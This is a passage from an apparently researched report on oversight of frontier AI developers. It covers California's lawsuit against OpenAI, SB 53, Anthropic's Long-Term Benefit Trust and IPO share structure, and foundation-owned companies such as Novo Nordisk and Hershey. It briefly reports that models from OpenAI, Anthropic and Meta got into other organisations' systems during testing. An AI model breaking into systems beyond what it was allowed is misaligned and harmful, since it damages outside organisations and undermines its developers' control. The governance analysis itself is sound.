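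Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a year of scheduled meetings had not given the attorney general a reliable way to find out what was happening inside OpenAI. He had to use the compulsory powers he would use against any other business.

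The suit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each breach of the Unfair Competition Law. The size of the penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted breaches. Eighty incidents, counted once each against both defendants, would come to $400,000, while counting a million misled customers the same way would bring the total to $5 billion. Any penalty on the Foundation would come from charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for the public than a fine.

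OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company statement listing its response, including a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to the affected organisations and stronger safeguards. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesman said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

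OpenAI is right that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But the allegations that it misled the public and withheld information concern OpenAI's own conduct, so another company's accident is no defence to them. The court has not yet tested any of this. A week after filing, Bonta explained the case to the public in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

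Other states have used their consumer laws too. Boone reports that at least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and vulnerable adults. Those states could sue even though they had no say in the restructuring.

### SB 53, which applies whoever owns the developer

The memorandum binds only OpenAI. Senate Bill 53, a California law in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models, whether they are charities, PBCs or founder-controlled companies. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and, as O'Melveny notes,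 let employees raise concerns anonymously.

Under the law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity (Fortune (2026)).

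This approach is weak because developers write the promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The new framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability. The older document also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while OpenAI says the new one applies to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones. A developer that may be fined for breaking a promise has good reason to promise less, especially about the kind of internal testing that went wrong in July.

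OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to make the law stricter. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought this might both help prevent a catastrophe and hinder OpenAI's competitors. Among other changes, OpenAI asked for mandatory independent audits. Smaller rivals would find these harder to afford, but the requirement would also cover developers over which no charity supervisor has authority, such as Meta and SpaceX.

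### Asking the public directly

Attorneys general decide for themselves what the public's interest is, but developers have occasionally asked people. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. The teams tested methods such as online deliberation and citizens' panels, and OpenAI said it would learn from the experiments.

Anthropic went further that year, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then turned the popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training, and trained a small experimental model on it. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its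 Claude 3 models.

These exercises reached people whom no board represents, and at Anthropic they had a small effect on a real product. But they were only advisory. The companies chose the questions and the participants and decided what to do with the answers, and participants could not object if the companies did nothing. Both companies asked the public how a model should talk to its users, but neither asked whether to release a model or accept an investor's terms.

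### How far two state officials can represent everyone

Bonta and Jennings are elected, so voters in their states can remove them. About 40 million people live in California and one million in Delaware, together roughly one in 200 of the people OpenAI says it serves. Someone in Nigeria or Japan has the same claim to benefit from AGI as a Californian, but can't vote for the attorneys general who defend that claim.

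The states also have their own interests. The memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI's contribution to California's economy, which it puts at over $1 billion a year, and its first clause commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. It makes sense for a Californian politician to want this, but it does nothing for the rest of humanity, and a state that values a company's jobs and taxes may hesitate to confront it. Companies that incorporate in Delaware fund a good part of that state's budget. Bonta's suit suggests that such interests did not stop him in the end, though his critics had asked him to do more, and sooner. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in May from over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups that wanted him to reopen the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial.

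Staff may be a greater constraint. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws, which implies that it had few such specialists before. The complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers besides Bonta. The memorandum lets the office bill the nonprofit for experts when it reviews a major transaction, but not for routine checks on whether OpenAI tests its models safely.

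Congress could also take some of these powers away. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter opposing a proposal to override state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). SB 53 would be an obvious target for such a proposal. Charity and consumer laws would probably be safer, since they are not specifically about AI.

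The public cannot enforce the settlement. The groups that wrote to Bonta can publish report cards and ask him to act, but the memorandum gives them no right to go to court if he declines. A future attorney general and OpenAI could also agree to end the memorandum without anyone else's consent.

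## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the stock market listing

Bonta and Jennings could set conditions for OpenAI because it began as a charity. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company with investors, not as a charity, so no state official supervises its mission the way California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's. The founders had to create their own overseer, and they chose a trust whose members own no part of Anthropic but elect most of its directors.

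### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic's first investment agreements, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect a director in 2023. The company then asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the plan, and in 2023 it announced the revised version as the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from externalities, the effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. A business that buys access to Claude can negotiate the price or go to a rival, but someone defrauded by a criminal using Claude has no say in that sale. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities and thought that the law did not yet deal with them adequately. Its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) lets directors take such harms into account but, as the company acknowledged, does not make them accountable to the people harmed, because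 only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

Anthropic created a trust that holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule: one director out of five, then two, then three. Each step depended on time or on milestones such as raising a given amount of money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. Investors who joined in the 2023 funding round or later got a board seat of their own.

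The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity; and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. Because the trustees elect their successors, shareholders cannot pack the trust, but nobody outside it can easily replace a bad trustee either. By 2026, Anthropic said the trustees made their choices in consultation with the company.

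Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust. It has the same purpose as the company and, unlike an ordinary trust, no named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. According to the Harvard forum's account, the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, but the public cannot. If the trustees stopped caring about humanity's interests, the right to sue them would therefore belong to the company and its stockholders, whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against humanity's.

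Anthropic intended the trust for extreme events and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business. The trust could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from foreign governments, before trying to be first to market. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter shortly before the listing, gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to warn their directors or replace them, but the trustees can act only through the board.

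Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Most changes need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

Anthropic's announcement did not give the size of these supermajorities. If 60 percent of the votes were enough, the founders and a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust, but if it took 95 percent, anyone with slightly more than 5 percent could protect it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That was a fair criticism of the evidence, but the trust might still have been quite strong.

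### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, with an offer price of $83, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. Before the listing, Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give its seven founders collective voting control, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

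Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of stock. In the table, the "general vote" covers most matters stockholders vote on, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
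| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three, because their single Class F share has more votes than all the Class A shares combined, even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

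The founders need very little equity to keep this power. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Together, the founders therefore own roughly 10 percent of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the general vote. Zuckerberg, by comparison, owns 13 percent of Meta.

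A majority of the founders in the LLC, four of the seven, decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, its voting power stays the same as founders leave, so with three left, two could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

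KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the elected directors in any one year. The Class T share has no expiry date.

The newest idea is Class E stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees get it for free, cannot profit from it, and lose it if they go to work for a rival. It lets them vote on a short list of matters. The most important is the trust's choice of directors, because a refusal can send some of those choices to a staff vote.

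Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, like SpaceX, and is exempt from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust is supposed to be a check on management, but its control of the board let a manager take a seat that Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for an independent director.

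### If a bidder bought the Class A shares

Suppose a rival wants Anthropic's technology and offers to buy all the Class A shares. At the offer price the whole company was worth about $1.4 trillion, so this would be by far the most expensive takeover in history. Every outside shareholder accepts, but the founders refuse to sell.

The bidder now has a little less than 49.9 percent of the general vote. It nominates three directors for the seats that the trust does not fill, but the Founder LLC votes against them with 50.1 percent and all three lose. The bidder has no vote on the four seats that the trust fills. Buying out Amazon and Google would not help, because their Class N shares would become Class A shares when sold to an outsider, and Class A as a whole cannot exceed 49.9 percent of the general vote. The bidder cannot end Anthropic's PBC status either, since the board has to propose that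 before stockholders vote on it.

The bidder would get a claim on most of Anthropic's profits but no control over how the company made them. The bidder could sue the directors for failing to balance the three interests that PBC law lists, though, judging by the MPower case, it would probably lose. If Twitter had had this structure in 2022, its directors could have refused Musk's offer without worrying that shareholders would replace them.

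The bidder would do much better if the founders fell out. If three wanted to accept its nominees, three objected and one abstained, the LLC would have no majority, and the Class F votes would be cast in proportion to the Class A votes. A bidder with nine-tenths of Class A would then get nine-tenths of the Class F votes too and elect all three directors. The founders' own Class A shares would also count, as would the shares of two charities that have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, an irrevocable right to vote for them. Rijo found these proxies among the exhibits to the prospectus.

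The bidder might also persuade the founders to sell. Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote, which implies that a founder who sold everything might lose it. If five of the seven left the LLC, the Class F share would disappear 90 days later, and the bidder would have the whole general vote. Because the terms are staggered, the bidder might need up to three years to fill all three seats.

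Even then, the trust would elect the other four. Any rule that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust would be most dangerous at this point, because a single buyer could hold the supermajority alone. Anthropic has considered the possibility that the Class T stock ends up with someone who does not share its mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions leave directors a lot of freedom, and the new owner would be choosing the directors.

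### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees come to believe that Amodei is taking unacceptable risks, and the other founders support him. The trustees cannot dismiss him. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They have to persuade the four directors they elected, who owe their duties to Anthropic and do not have to take instructions from the trust.

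If all four agree, they can dismiss Amodei by four votes to three. The founders could not prevent this with their 50.1 percent, because stockholders do not vote on who runs the company.

If one of the trust's four seats is empty, as one was when loops described the board in October 2026, the vote could split three to three. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own job would surely be a conflict, so the tie would stand and the motion would fail. The trustees would have to fill the seat before they could act, and doing so during a dispute would reveal their plans.

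If one of the four directors sided with Amodei, the trust could remove that director and choose another. But if a refusal sent the new choice to a staff vote and employees rejected it, the trust would still be one vote short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The trust's majority is therefore safer when the trust is content with its current directors than when it needs new ones quickly and the staff disagree with it.

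Winning the vote might not settle the matter. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and Amazon and Google could probably hire many of them. Losing Class E stock would hardly deter anyone, since it is worth no money. The founders could also keep Amodei on the board as one of their three directors.

The trust has some advantages over OpenAI's old board. Its directors have run large organisations, and the trustees are a separate group that can prepare a case, and perhaps a successor, without the chief executive present. But the trustees would have to show their evidence to several thousand employees, which OpenAI's directors never did.

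### What the trustees are known to have done

The trust's main recorded acts are its appointments to the board. By early 2026 it had chosen Jay Kreps, a technology executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. On 14 April it added Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. This filled four of the seven seats and gave the trust its first majority, after a wait of about three years. In practice the majority lasted only weeks, because Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops.

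An empty seat deprives the trust of its majority on the board as surely as a hostile shareholder would. There may have been good reasons for the delay, since a director of Anthropic must be free of conflicts with a company that sells to nearly every industry, which rules out many obvious candidates. Still, the trustees had the right to appoint someone, and they left the seat empty for five months shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

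The trust has had trouble keeping its own seats filled too. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remained by October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who had just joined. The fifth seat was vacant.

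That vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court who had been a trustee only since January, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, and a company may reasonably want to hire someone it has come to trust. But the trust's independence rests on its members having no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has such an interest even without owning shares. A rule that barred former trustees from working for the company for a few years would deal with this with few drawbacks.

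The trustees also give advice, which leaves little record. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The prospectus describes a more limited role. For instance, Anthropic has offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model is skilled at cyberattacks. Under the rules in the prospectus, the trustees could influence such a decision through advice or through the directors they had elected, but they could not order a limited release or forbid a wide one.

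The trustees' role in Anthropic's most disputed decision is harder to determine. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in 2023, the company would pause work on more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees could give an opinion but could not veto the change. It is unclear what they advised.

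The trust's directors could not have stopped the change by themselves. Even if Liddell had already joined, they held only three of the six occupied seats. But Anthropic did not restore the commitments after April, when the trust's directors became a majority. The trustees may have agreed with the company, or they may have thought the issue not important enough to contest. Either way, there is no sign that the trust made Anthropic keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

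Since then, Anthropic has given the trustees a place to comment in public, at the end of its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company intends to publish such a report every year, although Delaware law would have let it report only to shareholders, and only every two years. The report measures Anthropic against five goals, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Management still chose the goals and wrote the assessment. A trustee who disagreed could say so in the commentary, which follows the company's sixteen pages.

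### Three years without a published trust agreement

Until the listing, outsiders had to piece together the trust's powers from Anthropic's announcements and its charter, because the trust agreement was private. A voting agreement was also private. The trust appeared to be a party to it, and loops suggested that it might have bound the trust to choose directors in a certain way. On 22 October 2026, with the share sale weeks away, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still complained that the trust had enormous influence under undisclosed rules.

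Four days later the rules became public. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to the prospectus includes the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets behind some of its funding, but anyone can now look up the trust's terms.

Securities law got the trust agreement published after three years of requests from AI safety writers had failed. This supports Lévesque's point that a stock market listing brings stricter accountability. It is also a little embarrassing for a company whose charter names humanity as the beneficiary, because the agreement appeared when investors needed it, not when AI Lab Watch asked for it on the public's behalf. The trust had fewer directors then, and outsiders might have pressed for improvements before its structure was settled.

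### The case for the design, and the case against it

In its prospectus, Anthropic defends the founders' share by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Their share lets them resist the pressure for quick profits that a newly listed company faces. The trust in turn limits the founders. Like Musk at SpaceX, they can win any general vote, but he can also pick a majority of the board, while they can pick only three of Anthropic's seven directors. To take Anthropic in a new direction against the trust's wishes, they would need to win over one of the trust's directors or find a way around the trust.

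Anthropic also argues that the structure should be able to change. KSL quotes its aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This argument has some merit. Nobody has run a company like Anthropic before, and a trust that no one could ever amend might do a lot of harm if its members proved foolish or captured. But any process for correcting a bad trust could also be used to remove a good one.

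Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them leave. On this view, the trust is a succession plan. That may be useful, since founders die, retire and quarrel, and Alphabet's founders no longer run their company. But the trust would then matter least in the next few years, when Anthropic expects some of the most dangerous decisions about AI to arise.

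He also thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointments support his view. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the first trustees, and the four in office at the time of the prospectus came from global health, national security, economics and physics. The directors they have chosen came mainly from business and government. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a heavily regulated industry tests dangerous products. But neither man could be expected to spot a flaw in a technical safety argument without help.

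Experienced outsiders may still be a sensible choice. Expertise in AI did not help OpenAI's old board keep Altman out, and a former central banker at least has practice in making unpopular decisions and explaining them. The trust had a vacant seat, and ideally its members would include both AI experts and experienced outsiders.

Anthropic faces more financial pressure than its voting rules might suggest. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, but they also sell Anthropic computing power. Google can tie up to $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of rent, and then bought about $1 billion of stock at the listing. If the board held back a model for a year, sales would fall, and some of this funding could become unavailable when Anthropic most needed it.

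The listing gives the company some protection against that. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the sale, so Anthropic could survive a bad year. But he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the trustees' concerns would not reduce them. The trust can choose directors who are willing to lose money for the mission, but it has no money of its own to make this easier. The Public Benefit Fund, with shares worth about $70 billion at the offer price, is separate from the trust and is meant for donations and perhaps for helping people whom AI has put out of work.

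### Why Anthropic would not pause alone

Eight months after it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, Anthropic set out its position for investors in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the document as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. This reasoning is consistent, because if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers might take its place and it would lose its influence over how the industry behaves. OpenAI gave California's attorney general much the same argument for raising more capital.

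The argument's weakness is that if every developer uses it, nobody slows down. People who know Anthropic well and lose nothing if its shares fall would be well placed to judge whether the company makes the argument sincerely and whether it is still true. The trustees fit that description better than anyone else connected with Anthropic. If they concluded that the company should pause alone, they would have to find four directors who agreed, and those directors would have to persuade the staff.

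## Foundations, trusts and independent boards at older companies

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, in its present form, are too new to have much of a record. But nonprofits have owned businesses since the nineteenth century, and some ordinary companies have promised not to overrule an independent board.

### Danish companies owned by foundations

Foundations own so many companies in Denmark that economists can study them statistically. Typically, a founder gives a controlling stake to an independent nonprofit whose purpose under its charter is to preserve the company and often also to support good causes. The founder cannot take the gift back. Since nobody owns the foundation, the founder's heirs cannot sell it to a bidder.

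Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies. They averaged 817 employees, against 38 for the others, so the researchers also compared them with large firms and with family firms.

A foundation-owned company had a 30 percent chance of surviving beyond the age of 40, compared with 10 percent for the other companies. Foundation-owned companies also relied less on debt, and they kept their managers longer once the researchers allowed for differences such as how many managers each company had. After a year of losses, however, their managers were no more secure than those at other companies, so foundations seem to be patient owners that still respond to losses. The differences were smaller when the researchers compared foundation-owned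 companies with family firms, which closed or merged at about the same rate, so some of the benefit may come from having any committed owner.

A founder often creates the foundation late in life or in a will, perhaps thirty years after starting the business. Companies that failed before then never had the chance to become foundation-owned, so their failures count only against the comparison group. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but note that the gap persists among older companies. Of the ordinary companies still operating at 30, 80 percent had gone by the age of 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison excludes early failures, but founders may also choose foundations for the companies they expect to last. Thomsen and colleagues do not claim to have shown that foundation ownership causes companies to survive longer.

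Foundation-owned companies appear to be at least as profitable as others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied listed companies around the world in which a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20 percent of the votes. It matched the 97 that had enough data with companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1 percent a year on their assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10 percent for the others. Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will earn less, because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well.

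Selection could also explain this result. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could predict profits so far ahead. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that founders chose promising companies to put under foundations. But the data begin in 2001, so they leave out any company that failed under a foundation before then.

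Industrial foundations helped to pay for both studies. The first did not mention this, but *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) later added the names of nine funders, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. These foundations would welcome evidence that foundations are good owners, though their funding doesn't make the results wrong.

For people outside a company, its conduct matters more than its profits. Copenhagen Business School's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* reports that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher than comparable firms on environmental and social ratings between 2003 and 2020. Dammann found no such difference for public benefit corporations, but the sample was very small.

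These companies are still very different from an AI developer with a safety mission. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, separates two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. The nonprofit may want income to spend on research or charity, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does, or it may want to control how the business behaves, which was the point of OpenAI's original structure. Most of the Danish evidence concerns foundations that want income. Those foundations succeed when their companies are profitable, but a nonprofit that controls an AI developer for the sake of safety may sometimes have to give up profit to succeed.

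Even foundations that only had to give money away needed supervision. Eldar and Ørberg cite a Danish government survey which found that 64.4 percent of them paid out nothing in 1982. They put most of their income into building up their reserves and businesses. Parliament passed a law two years later, and a public authority can now order a foundation to make reasonable payments. Checking whether a foundation has made its grants is much easier than checking whether a company has been careful enough with a dangerous technology.

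### Paying for growth out of profits

Foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most of their own expansion, because a foundation that wants to keep control will be reluctant to sell new shares. Thomsen and colleagues give this as one reason not to impose foundation ownership on every company. Danish foundation-owned companies also tend to grow more slowly and take fewer risks than others. Slow growth is a more serious problem for a frontier AI developer than for a brewer, because the developer would soon fall behind the frontier.

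Suppose a foundation owns 26 percent of a developer, and each year the developer sells investors new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company. After five years the foundation would own about 15 percent. Special voting shares can preserve its control, but each sale gives investors another chance to ask for changes, as they did at OpenAI before its restructuring.

Eldar and Ørberg argue that US law worries too much about donors who influence a nonprofit and too little about outside investors in its company. Investors with a minority of the votes, or none, still have leverage if the company cannot survive without their money. They propose a nonprofit board independent of anyone with a financial interest in the business. This would prevent a conflict of interest on the board, but the company would still need the investors' money.

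Stock market investors may also weaken a foundation's influence. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar unlisted ones, and invested considerably less. They suspect that pressure for short-term earnings is the cause. The listed companies may have differed in other ways, but the finding is at least a warning for Anthropic, and for OpenAI if it lists.

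### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of its shares but has about 77 percent of the votes. In 2025 the share price slumped as the company fell behind its American rival Eli Lilly. Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive that summer, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive who chaired the foundation, began attending board meetings as an observer.

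Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors* reports that the board then wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, announced that he and six other directors would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen to replace Lund. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that only the head of the foundation's holding company and four employee-elected directors stayed on.

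The foundation prevailed because it held a majority of the votes and could appoint the directors. It didn't have to prove that it was right, and Lund's board had no practical way to resist. The foundation also handled the change better than OpenAI's directors did in 2023, because it named its candidates more than three weeks before the vote.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had an easier task than OpenAI's board, though, because it was removing directors whom few employees knew rather than a popular chief executive. A scientist who left Novo Nordisk for Eli Lilly could not take the patents and factories, whereas OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's technology. Drug sales also pay for Novo Nordisk's research, so no investor could threaten to withhold next year's funding.

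The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power for commercial ends. It wanted to speed up structural change and restore momentum, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*. Other shareholders wanted much the same. The episode is good evidence that a nonprofit can remove a board, but gives little reason to expect one to do so to delay a profitable product. The foundation depends on Novo Nordisk for most of its income, so a falling share price hurts its charitable work. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar reason to care about growth, but Anthropic's trust does not, because it has no stake.

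Sørensen's election also put one person in charge of both the foundation and the company's board. Hansmann, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, reports that foundation-owned companies perform better when the foundation's board is more distant from the company's managers. One explanation is that more distant foundation directors judge the business more as an outside owner would. On that evidence, Novo Nordisk's new arrangement is a change for the worse, and OpenAI's two overlapping boards are worse still.

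### The attempt to sell Hershey

In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey created a trust to support a school for poor children, and he later gave it control of his company. By 2002 the trust held 31 percent of the common shares and 77 percent of the votes, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. Hershey stock made up more than half of the trust's $5.4 billion endowment.

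That July the trustees announced that they might sell Hershey. Education Week (2002) quotes them as saying they had a duty "to diversify and protect the assets of the trust". This was reasonable, because the school could lose most of its money if the chocolate business failed. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered about $12.5 billion for Hershey.

Former pupils and residents of the town of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company, were furious. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked the court that supervises charitable trusts to stop the sale, and in September a judge temporarily blocked it. The trustees' lawyer told an appeals court that Fisher was intruding on their lawful powers (Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*). But the trustees soon gave up the sale and, according to Just Food, promised Fisher not to sell control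 without the court's approval.

The trustees had the votes to sell the company, so the outcome depended on who could take them to court. Attorney General Fisher had that power, but it is unclear whether he used it for the right people. The trust existed for the schoolchildren, but Fisher's main argument was that a sale could cost the town jobs and tax revenue (Levy, in *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*). He also proposed a law requiring trustees to consider the community before selling. He was running for governor of Pennsylvania at the time, which gave him a reason to favor the town's adults, who could vote.

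Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used changes in Hershey's market value to estimate that shareholders lost about $2.7 billion when the sale failed. The trust held 31 percent of the shares, so its part of the loss would have been roughly $840 million, or more than $600,000 for each of the school's 1,300 pupils. The estimate excludes what the town might have lost if a buyer had closed the factory, but the officer responsible for protecting the charity probably made it poorer. By 2016 Hershey accounted for more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, and Sitkoff told Fortune (2016) that this exposed money for needy children to "needless risk".

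Fisher's success shows that an attorney general can stop a multibillion-dollar deal, which should encourage people who rely on California and Delaware to supervise OpenAI. The case also suggests that the state may confuse the charity's beneficiaries with its own voters. California's agreement with OpenAI carries some of the same risk because it includes a clause on the headquarters.

Fisher could protect the town by keeping Hershey's ownership as it was, because the company made a steady profit and did not need new shareholders. If a court froze the ownership of an AI developer, the developer might be unable to pay for its next model. Unlike Hershey's trustees, the developer could then tell the attorney general that blocking the deal would destroy the charity's main asset.

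### Ben & Jerry's independent board

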